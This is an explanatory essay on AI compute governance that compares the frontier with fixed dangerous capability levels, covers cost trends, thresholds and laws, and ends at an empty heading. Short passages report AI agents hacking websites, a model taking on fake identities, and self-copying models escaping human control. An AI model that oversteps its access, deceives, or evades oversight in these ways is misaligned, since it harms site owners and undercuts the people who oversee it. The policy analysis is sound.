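# Fixed Capability Thresholds and the Moving Frontier in Judging the AI Risk from Small Teams

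## What it means to reach the frontier and to reach a fixed level

The frontier is the capability of the best AI models that exist at a given date, and it moves whenever somebody releases a better one. A fixed level is a capability that stays the same over time, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Matching the frontier gets more expensive each year, while reaching a fixed level gets cheaper once somebody has already reached it.

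The difference between reaching the frontier and reaching a fixed level matters most for judging small teams, meaning up to a few dozen people with at most some tens of millions of dollars and no large organization behind them. Whether such a team can match today's best models is a separate question from whether, and by what date, it can reach a particular dangerous level. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about the other. A small team could have no hope of keeping up with the leading companies and still build something dangerous one day, and a steep fall in training costs doesn't mean it is about to catch up with them.

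The reception of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 shows how easily the two get mixed up. DeepSeek had put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million, and on some important tasks V3 came close to the best American models. A common reading was that the company had done for $6 million what had cost its American rivals billions. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, at a price roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in costs. The $6 million was the price of a level that others had already passed. Companies at the frontier enjoy the same savings but put them into smarter models, so their budgets keep rising. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of those American rivals, and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, but the distinction holds whatever one thinks of the policy. (DeepSeek was not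 a small team either. It reportedly had some 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion.)

### What a model costs

Developers train a modern AI model by running a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses a figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At the 30% utilization the paper assumes, a single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that period, would need about 2,100 years to perform that many operations, and ten thousand H100s would need about eleven weeks.

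Compute gets so much attention because adding more of it has improved models fairly predictably, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Amodei gives a made-up but typical example in which a model that costs $1 million solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%.

Two things change what a given sum of money can achieve. One is hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks such trends, finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

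The other is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it by the resources an algorithm uses to learn from data. The name is a little misleading because most measurements also include improvements in the data itself, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the gains. Here the term covers improvements in both algorithms and data.

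OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. A recent project called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a suite of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on one eight-chip machine, for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. In the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests four factors that might multiply to give this total: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering tuned to the particular setup and 8 from better data. He offers the split as a plausibility check, not a measurement. The total is more certain than the individual factors, but it also depends on the test, because a different set of tasks would have put the "GPT-2 level" somewhere else.

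Some ways of reaching a fixed capability level avoid much of the cost of training. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which passes on much of the teacher's ability at lower cost. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, though someone still had to pay for the teacher's training. Open-weight models avoid even more of the cost, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. This also greatly reduces the hardware needed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few.

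### Catching up is not the same as moving ahead

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the training compute needed to reach an already achieved capability level falls each year. If a level first took 10^25 FLOP and someone reached it a year later with 2 × 10^24, the catch-up rate over that year was five. This rate covers only compute, and multiplying it by the yearly gain in hardware price-performance gives the factor by which the dollar cost falls.

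Scher's post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* separates this from algorithmic progress at the frontier, and the separation is worth keeping because the two quantities answer different questions and need not be equal. Catch-up is something one can observe. It takes a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute for each model, and then one looks at how the smallest amount of compute that suffices for a given score has come down. (The estimates that Barnett cites run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so "observe" should not suggest precision.)

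Progress at the frontier is how quickly the best models improve through better methods, for a given growth in compute. Researchers often express it as effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to perform as well. If a new method is equivalent to using four times the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Nobody has done the larger run with the older method, so researchers usually train a family of small models with that method, measure how their performance grows with compute, and extrapolate.

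Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers can train on data generated by the first model to reach a level. They also know that the level can be reached, which makes it easier to justify trying. But Scher also gives a reason why frontier progress could be faster. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better algorithm there may improve models as much as a very large increase in compute would. So a high catch-up rate shortens the wait until a small team reaches a level that frontier models have already reached, but it is weak evidence about how fast the best models will improve.

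### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put hardware and algorithms into one small model. Let i be the money an actor spends on training compute. Hardware price-performance, written f_h, converts the money into a budget b of operations:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, written f_a, converts the operations into performance p, provided the actor has enough training data:

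p = f_a(b)

Putting the first line into the second gives performance directly from money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function f_c, for compute investment efficiency. Both of its parts rise over time. The same money buys more operations next year and the same operations yield more performance, so for any sum i

f_c(i) next year > f_c(i) this year.

Two effects follow from that inequality. The performance effect is that rising efficiency gives every actor, including the leaders, more capability for the same money. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. If a sum i\* is just enough to reach performance p\* this year, it buys more than p\* next year. Since performance rises continuously with spending, some smaller sum must then buy exactly p\*. On a graph with money on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis,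 the performance effect is the curve's upward shift, and the access effect is the same shift measured to the left.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, made this argument about data before it was applied to compute, and named both effects. They took a function f that gives performance from an amount of data d, and assumed that more data always helps, though eventually by less and less. A more data-efficient method performs as if the user had more data, so performance becomes f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d. The simplest versions of g add a constant amount to d or multiply it by a constant factor. A "twofold" gain in compute efficiency refers to the multiplying version.

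In this model, performance means a technical score, such as how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Capability means what an AI model can do in the world, and a fixed level is a level of capability. Pilz and colleagues connect the two by supposing that an AI model acquires some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain value. They then follow a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with an unchanging budget. At first none has Capability X. The large investor gains it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual after a third, by which time the other two have moved well beyond it. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level and some other class of models reaching it. The curves are only schematic, so they give no lengths for these lags. Pilz and colleagues also do not specify the performance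 value at which a capability appears, and they warn that capabilities can emerge abruptly while performance improves smoothly.

The model assumes that all actors share the efficiency gains equally. In the multiplying version, this means that only relative spending determines how far behind the frontier a team is, while the date at which it reaches a fixed level depends heavily on efficiency. If better methods and chips make everybody's dollar worth ten times as much, a team that spends a hundredth of what the leader spends still has a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. Tucker and colleagues made the related point that if everyone has the same algorithms and otherwise keeps the same assets, better efficiency doesn't change the competitors' rank order.

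Equal sharing is a simplification that Pilz and colleagues drop later in their paper. Leading companies keep methods secret, and some design their own chips. Some improvements are also scale-dependent, meaning that their savings grow with the size of the training run and may be negligible in small runs. In either case, the small team gets less than an equal share of the benefit and reaches any given level later than the simple model implies.

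Reaching a fixed level and reaching the frontier become nearly the same thing when a task has a ceiling and the leaders are close to it, because the frontier then hardly moves. For example, programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little left to gain since.

### Four years in numbers

Pilz and colleagues hold each actor's spending constant in their basic example, but real leaders increase theirs. They quote training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, which is growth of around 2.8-fold a year. An example with growing budgets is therefore more useful, though its numbers are illustrative.

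Suppose the best model today costs $100 million to train and has just reached some dangerous level of capability. The cost of reaching that level falls by a factor of three each year, and the cost of a frontier training run grows by a factor of 2.5. A small team has $2 million.

| Years from now | Cost of the fixed level | Cost of a frontier run | Share of a frontier run that $2 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
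| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1/50 |
| 1 | $33 million | $250 million | 1/125 |
| 2 | $11 million | $625 million | about 1/310 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $1.6 billion | about 1/780 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $3.9 billion | about 1/1,950 |

After four years the team can afford to reach the dangerous level with money to spare, but its budget covers only about a two-thousandth of the cost of a frontier run, down from a fiftieth at the start. The figures in both columns are correct, but a reader who tracked only the last column would conclude that small teams were becoming irrelevant, while one who tracked only the second would see the danger arriving on schedule.

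The table also reflects the performance effect, though less visibly. Costs have fallen 81-fold by year four, so the team's $2 million buys what $162 million would have bought at the start, which is why the team can pass the old frontier. The leader's $3.9 billion buys what $316 billion would have bought.

If a level costs C today, the team has a budget B and the cost falls by a factor r each year, the team will reach that level in log(C/B) / log(r) years. For the team with $2 million, that is log 50 / log 3, or a little over three and a half years. A team with $20 million would wait about a year and a half. Ten times the money shortens the wait by only about two years, so at this pace even large differences between small budgets matter a good deal less than the rate r. A threefold annual fall is a cautious assumption, because with hardware improving by 49% a year it requires a catch-up rate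 of only about two, below the bottom of Barnett's range. With a catch-up rate of three, the cost would fall about 4.5-fold a year and the team with $2 million would arrive after about two years and seven months.

The $1.2 million covers one successful training run by people who already know how to do it. It excludes salaries, failed attempts and data collection. Amodei makes the same point about DeepSeek's $6 million, which covered one run and not the research behind it. The whole second column is also based on the assumption that the savings reach the team.

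### Relative and absolute capability

These figures matter for compute governance, which controls access to AI chips and large data centers in order to govern what people build with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the falling compute requirement for any given capability the "most widely discussed structural threat" to this approach. How serious the threat is depends on what compute governance is meant to achieve.

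Barnett wants to ban the training of dangerous models, and danger here is a fixed level of capability. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to develop a model that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. This definition doesn't depend on how good the best models are. If the compute needed to train such a model drops below the legal limit, regulators have to lower the limit. If it drops far enough, people can train the model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In Barnett's most extreme case, a single consumer graphics card is enough, and governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. In the example above, a regulator with this aim would have to keep lowering the limit as the figures in the second column fall.

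A regulator who wants to oversee whoever builds the most capable models is in a much easier position, because those models keep needing more compute. Sastry and colleagues write that how far rising efficiency undermines compute governance "largely depends on the importance of relative versus absolute capabilities". They say the compute needed to reach a fixed level, such as that of GPT-4 in 2023, will decrease. The compute needed to reach the frontier, meaning whatever GPT-5 and GPT-6 would turn out to be, will increase, and only a few actors will be able to pay for it. They add that this second prediction could fail if larger training runs stopped producing better models or if developers learned to spread a single run across many scattered data centers.

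## The case for measuring small teams against the frontier

On this view, the worst new dangers come from the most capable models, which only a few very large developers can build. A team with a few million dollars falls further behind these developers every year, so a regulator with a limited staff should watch the large developers and mostly leave small teams alone. Small teams may still become dangerous eventually, but the argument holds as long as a large developer reaches each danger first, and early enough for governments to prepare before others follow.

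### Why large developers reach new dangers first

The developer with the most effective compute reaches a new capability first, even if it doesn't intend to. Pilz and colleagues expect this to hold for harmful capabilities, such as hacking, bioweapon design and evading human control, as much as for useful ones. For a while, probably only the leading developers have the new capability. A government that tests their models can then learn of the danger while it has only a few companies to deal with.

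Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls these "anticipated" risks, meaning harms from capabilities that models lack today but may soon gain. It proposes a compute threshold between GPT-4 and the expected size of GPT-5. Developers would have to test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would restrict a model only if the test results justified it. If tests found nothing dangerous at the GPT-5 level, the threshold would go up again. The article argues that a single threshold can work because leading models tend to arrive in waves of similar ability and compute.

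Some events of 2026 fit the claim. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists a group of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, others that hacked into a German website and used it as a message board, and an Anthropic model that took on several fake identities. These models all came from leading companies, but testers and journalists also watch those companies most closely, so the events support the claim less than they seem to.

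Specialized biological models are an exception because they can be dangerous without being large. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar tools could help somebody develop a bioweapon. They also warn that a developer may not notice everything its model can do, and that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after the public has the model. The first developer to have a capability may therefore not be the first to know about it, so the argument works only if testing is mandatory.

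### How the lead grows

The leaders pull further ahead mainly because they keep raising their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, most of it from the largest spenders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites four- to fivefold annual growth in the training compute of frontier models. A small team with a fixed budget gains compute only as chips get cheaper, so its compute as a share of the leader's falls by about two-thirds each year.

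Private methods add to the leader's advantage. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but its 2023 publication on GPT-4 contained almost none of that information. New methods still spread when somebody leaks them, when researchers change employers or when another group has the same idea, but this takes time, and until then only the leader benefits from the savings. Companies such as Google that design their own chips probably also pay less for them than outside customers do. Pilz and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that leaders could use their best models to improve chips and algorithms, and so extend the lead further.

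None of this can go on indefinitely, since no company can keep multiplying its spending every year. But this view only requires the lead to last long enough for governments to use it.

### Stronger models as a defense

Leading developers could use their lead to protect everyone else. Suppose a small team trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. By then the leading developers have better models, which can search the same software first so that its owners can fix it. The leading developers can also run many more copies at once, and Pilz and colleagues think this could sustain a defense even where the best models have stopped improving much. The leading developers' advantage in model quality is largest over individuals and others with little compute, so this defense is more plausible against small teams than against a hostile state or a reckless company.

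The case for measuring small teams against the frontier is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. In computer security, attackers and defenders compete over the same systems, so an attacker of fixed ability becomes less dangerous as defenders improve. A toxin or a virus acts on the human body, which doesn't improve with the frontier. Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. They expect biotechnology to favor the attacker, perhaps heavily.

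Someone also has to build and deploy the defense, and governments may have to pay companies to do it. Automated defenders may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human, and protecting people from manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages. Settling these issues takes time, which uses up part of the lead. And if developers can't reliably control their most advanced models, those models are poorly suited to defense.

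### A line that moves with the frontier

A frontier-connected threshold is a legal line set relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning describe how one might work. Every three months, a regulator notes the size of the largest model. Until the next update, any new model at least a tenth of that size comes with extra duties to report or disclose. An absolute compute threshold, by contrast, stays at a set number such as 10^25 FLOP until somebody changes it.

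Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They start with the total compute used for AI work, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate averages a historical rate of 6.3 and a published forecast of 3.4, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily, a choice they call subjective. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database. In those data, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take about 90% of the training compute. The largest model takes between 5% and 50%, and they draw a new share from that range for each run of the forecast. The medians and 90% intervals from 1,000 runs are as follows.

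| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the third is a yearly figure, so comparing 165 with 15 overstates the difference. The like-for-like comparison for 2028 is 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP against 15 near the frontier, which is still a large difference for an agency that must review the paperwork.

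A short calculation shows where the steady count comes from. Let T be all the compute spent in a year on training released models, and let s be the largest run's share of it, so that the largest run has size L = sT. In the historical pattern, the fraction of compute that goes to models of size x or smaller is roughly x/L. Dividing the compute spent at each size by that size gives the number of models there, and adding these up from L/10 to L gives

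N = (T/L) × ln 10 ≈ 2.3/s

The total T cancels out, so the count depends only on the largest run's share, however fast the industry grows. The middle value of s in the forecast is about 0.16, which gives 14 or 15 models, as in the table. For a fixed threshold X, the number of new models each year is ln(L/X)/s, which rises as L grows. If L grows about fourfold a year, this number increases by roughly nine each year. The medians for 10^25 FLOP imply 22, 32, 40 and 48 new models in successive years.

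So the projected count stays steady largely because Kumar and Manning assume that s has no trend from 2025 to 2028. If twice as many developers trained models at the largest scale and the top run's share halved, the count would double. The historical counts are less steady, with 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest in the four years from 2020. Kumar and Manning point out that all four counts fall inside their model's intervals, but they had fitted the model to data from the same years, so this is a fairly easy test.

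Epoch AI had recorded 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 23. By mid-April 2025 it had recorded 30, six of them released in the previous two months. At three a month, the total would have reached about 55 by December, above their median of 45 but inside their interval. For 10^26 FLOP, Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, quotes an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. That is near Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 and near the bottom of their interval for the end of 2027. Because the projection is also a forecast, its agreement with theirs does not confirm either one. A full count at the end of 2026 would be a proper test, since their medians for that date are 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26 FLOP.

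The database includes only models that are costly, widely used or otherwise notable, so the medians are probably too low, though less so near the frontier. The counts also don't directly give the number of models that any one law would cover. The EU, for example, wouldn't regulate a model available only in China, but it might regulate companies that modify someone else's model.

A moving line also has practical difficulties. The regulator has to know the size of the largest run, and by 2023 leading developers were already reluctant to reveal how much compute they used. And if one company trained a model five times larger than any before it, the line would rise and the rule would stop covering some other models, although nothing about them had changed.

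### What existing laws measure

Lawmakers who speak of "frontier models" have mostly written fixed numbers into law. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. (It set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which covers part of the gap that AlphaFold illustrates.) According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a model above the 10^26 threshold would have been larger than any before it. That changed in February 2025 when, as Maldonado notes, Grok 3 became the first model to cross the threshold.

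| Law | Absolute elements | Relative elements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP (Article 51) | "High-impact capabilities" defined by reference to the most advanced models (Article 3(64)); developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is inferior to those |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; strictest rules only for developers with at least $500 million in revenue | None in the definition |
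| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | California's language | None in the definition |
| Illinois SB 315 | Matches California | None in the definition |

The European law comes closest to a frontier-connected rule. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model is comparable to the best ones. As the frontier advances, more developers above the threshold should be able to show that their models are inferior. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission can also raise or lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

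California's threshold is more rigid. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet objections by excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million. They also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers with an annual report that makes recommendations to the legislature. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the compute count, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A small team that downloads a very large open-weight model and modifies it with little compute doesn't appear to qualify.

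New York's legislators made the same choice. Their original act covered distilled models, the most obvious route for a team without much compute, but Maldonado reports that the 2026 amendments removed them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, shows the choice most clearly. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test set a fixed level of capability that would have applied however cheap such models became. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The final text required a model to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds, so a team with $2 million could never have come under it by training its own model.

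These laws mostly impose duties and leave developers free to train what they like. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model's capabilities before releasing it and to review their safety frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. With duties like these, setting the threshold too low creates unnecessary paperwork, while setting it too high leaves some models unreported that should have been covered.

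### The bills before Congress

The federal proposals pending in December 2026 would give the government more power, but several take the same approach to whom they cover. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 had compute, revenue and spending thresholds that were meant to rise, since a new Under Secretary of Commerce could increase them by rule, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, praised the bill for focusing on only a handful of companies, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Trahan has since put forward a revised version. The draft Great American AI Act uses the same threshold as California, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. An earlier bill, which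 would have had the Department of Energy run evaluations, also used 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described that threshold as deliberately high and meant only for frontier-class models.

The public announcements of the two newest proposals identify the covered models by their position at the frontier and give no compute figure. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier artificial intelligence". Senator Adam Schiff's news release on his MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, promises oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". This phrase equates the most advanced development with the most dangerous, and anyone arguing for measuring against the frontier has to show that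 the two coincide.

MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act would both give the government control over releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Jacobs and two colleagues, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let a federal center require companies to keep within limits on capability growth or development inputs, which comes closer than the other bills to controlling training. Another bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would ban superintelligence.

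### What happens to yesterday's dangerous level

A threshold that rises with the frontier eventually exempts every level it once covered, dangerous or not. Suppose the largest training run used 10^27 FLOP and produced a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would then be 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold passes 10^27 FLOP after about a year and a half, and anybody can then repeat the original run without being covered by the rule.

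By then nobody would need the full 10^27, so the release comes sooner. With a catch-up rate of three, the compute needed for the dangerous level falls while the line rises, and the two meet after

log 10 / log(4.5 × 3) ≈ 0.88 years

That is between ten and eleven months. The run would still take more than a third of the original compute, so mid-sized companies would benefit first. If the original run cost $100 million, the team with $2 million from the earlier example would reach the same capability level after about two years and seven months, long after the rule had stopped applying to it. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would cover that level for about two years and one month. It also eventually stops working, because the capability achievable with that much compute keeps rising.

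Maldonado argues that a compute threshold can be both too broad and too narrow, because a growing number of harmless models exceed 10^26 while efficient training and distillation produce capable models below it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) adds that capability increasingly comes from the software built around a model and the compute used to run it, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. Maldonado proposes a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which officials would update regularly to identify the models that represent "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks". But a definition that tracks one of these can miss the other, since a capability that could cause mass casualties stays on a list of dangerous capabilities after the frontier has moved past it.

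Defenders of a rising line answer that oversight takes money and skilled people, and both are scarce. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models above a fixed line could strain governments and burden more and more developers. The Transformer article argues that without a compute filter, somebody would have to run expensive evaluations on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and startups would suffer most. This is a good reason not to test every model, but it doesn't settle which way the line should move. Kumar and Manning's other option is to keep the wide scope, lighten the duties on less risky models and hire more staff.

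The history of export controls partly supports measuring small teams against the frontier. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers above a fixed speed. Commercial computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Later the measure of speed became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. *Legal Considerations* presents this history as a warning about slow updating, since an ordinary change to an American regulation can take from several months to several years. A threshold that follows the frontier automatically would avoid that delay, but it would also release older machines or models from control without anyone deciding that they were safe.

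A more principled reason to stop applying frontier rules to older models is that regulators understand them better. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a law could define frontier models partly by how little regulators know about them, so that a model leaves the category once they understand its capabilities and risks. American chemicals law already treats new substances differently from those on an official list. This approach makes sense for rules meant to catch surprises. But if regulators have studied a model and found that it can help a novice build a weapon, that finding is a reason to keep controlling it.

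The remaining reply is that other measures can deal with later spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, controlling laboratory equipment and using the leaders' models for defense. How well these work depends on how much time passes between a leader discovering a dangerous capability and careless or malicious people getting it, so Pilz and colleagues want leaders to share what they find and to be cautious about publishing model parameters. They say oversight of large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", provided those risks come from the most capable models. They think governments might have to directly restrict the development and spread of models at a given level of performance if individuals could cause great harm with them or if nobody could control them.

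The Transformer article sets aside whether thresholds should eventually rise with the frontier or fall to catch smaller dangerous models, and deals only with how to spot a danger when it first appears. It proposes raising the threshold only if tests at the current level find nothing dangerous. Once a test finds a danger, the condition for raising the threshold is no longer met, and the regulator has a fixed level to worry about.

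## The case for measuring small teams against a fixed dangerous level

A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can still do it after somebody builds a better model. People who measure small teams against a fixed level of capability therefore ask when the cost of reaching that level will fall within a team's budget, rather than how far the team is behind the frontier. On this view, the largest developers matter mainly because they reach the dangerous level first.

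The most developed version of this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Barnett works there and helped write MIRI's draft agreement for such a halt, so Barnett's paper and the agreement don't independently support each other. Others also define the problem by a fixed level. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this phrase to mean controlling when anyone develops AI models above a specified capability level.

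### What counts as dangerous

Barnett's category of catastrophically dangerous models includes those that are harmful only through what they help to build or what somebody could turn them into. A small team becomes a concern once it can build the cheapest model in the category, so each addition to the definition makes that happen sooner.

Modifying an existing model is probably the cheapest option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. If a company publishes a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a team could fine-tune it with less than 10^23. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* prices 10^24 FLOP at around $1 million, so the fine-tuning would cost less than about $100,000. Fine-tuning won't make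 every model dangerous, but if it could make a published model dangerous, Barnett's definition already counts that model as dangerous.

Including models that help with AI research also matters because simply running one can improve training methods, which lowers the cost of every other dangerous model. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before these models exist, even if the models couldn't hurt anybody directly. Developers may be especially tempted to build them, because the danger is less obvious than with a model that can cause harm immediately.

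### How falling costs undermine a limit

Barnett considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, backed by monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. The ban works only while models trained below the limit are harmless and training a dangerous model takes a cluster large enough to monitor. Rising efficiency undermines both conditions, though usually not at the same time. Regulators can lower the limit when a dangerous model starts to need less compute than the law allows. But once an unmonitored cluster is enough to train one, people can do so in secret whatever the limit is.

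Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today and the limit is 10^24. MIRI would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored, and by its figures such a cluster can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in six months. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the slow end of the range that Barnett quotes, it reaches the limit after

log(10^26 / 10^24) / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

and comes within reach of the sixteen chips after

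log(10^26 / (2.5 × 10^23)) / log 3 ≈ 5.5 years

Regulators would have about fifteen months between the two dates. At the fast end of the range, a 60-fold fall each year, they would have about four months. The starting figure of 10^26 is invented, but the gap depends only on the rate and on how far the limit is above what a hidden cluster can do.

Distributed training could shorten the gap further. If developers learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each legal, they could use a great deal of compute without anyone noticing. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their maximum size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks. More speculatively, a new kind of AI that needs far less compute could make the whole approach obsolete.

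### Why it is easier to restrain training than use

A government could instead let people train whatever they like and police what they do with the models. Barnett thinks this is much harder. A few chips can run a frontier model, so the government would have to monitor even small clusters and either detect prohibited work on them or verify that they ran only approved models. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reasons from the human brain's computation and memory that a retail gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run AI at human level and speed. If that is even roughly right, controlling the use of such a model would eventually require controlling home computers.

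Deleting a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem, because its developer can't prove to other countries that no copies remain. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Training also produces copies, since developers run many instances on different chips and save versions during training. Outsiders might steal a copy, and a developer could secretly keep one much more easily. Barnett concludes that once a company has created a dangerous model, even without releasing it, governments should probably at least monitor what the company runs and watch for leaks. If the parameters become public, a small team can use the model without a training budget.

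Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are "almost impossible" to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new paradigms, including methods that get more out of a model by running it for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help

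All five involve knowledge or software, which people can copy almost effortlessly. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse, since inspectors can still find physical objects, and rates states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, since governments can change their minds. Barnett gives no method for these ratings, but the pattern is plausible and explains the urgency of the argument. A government can relax rules it imposed too early, but it may be unable to restrain AI if it waits too long.

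### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

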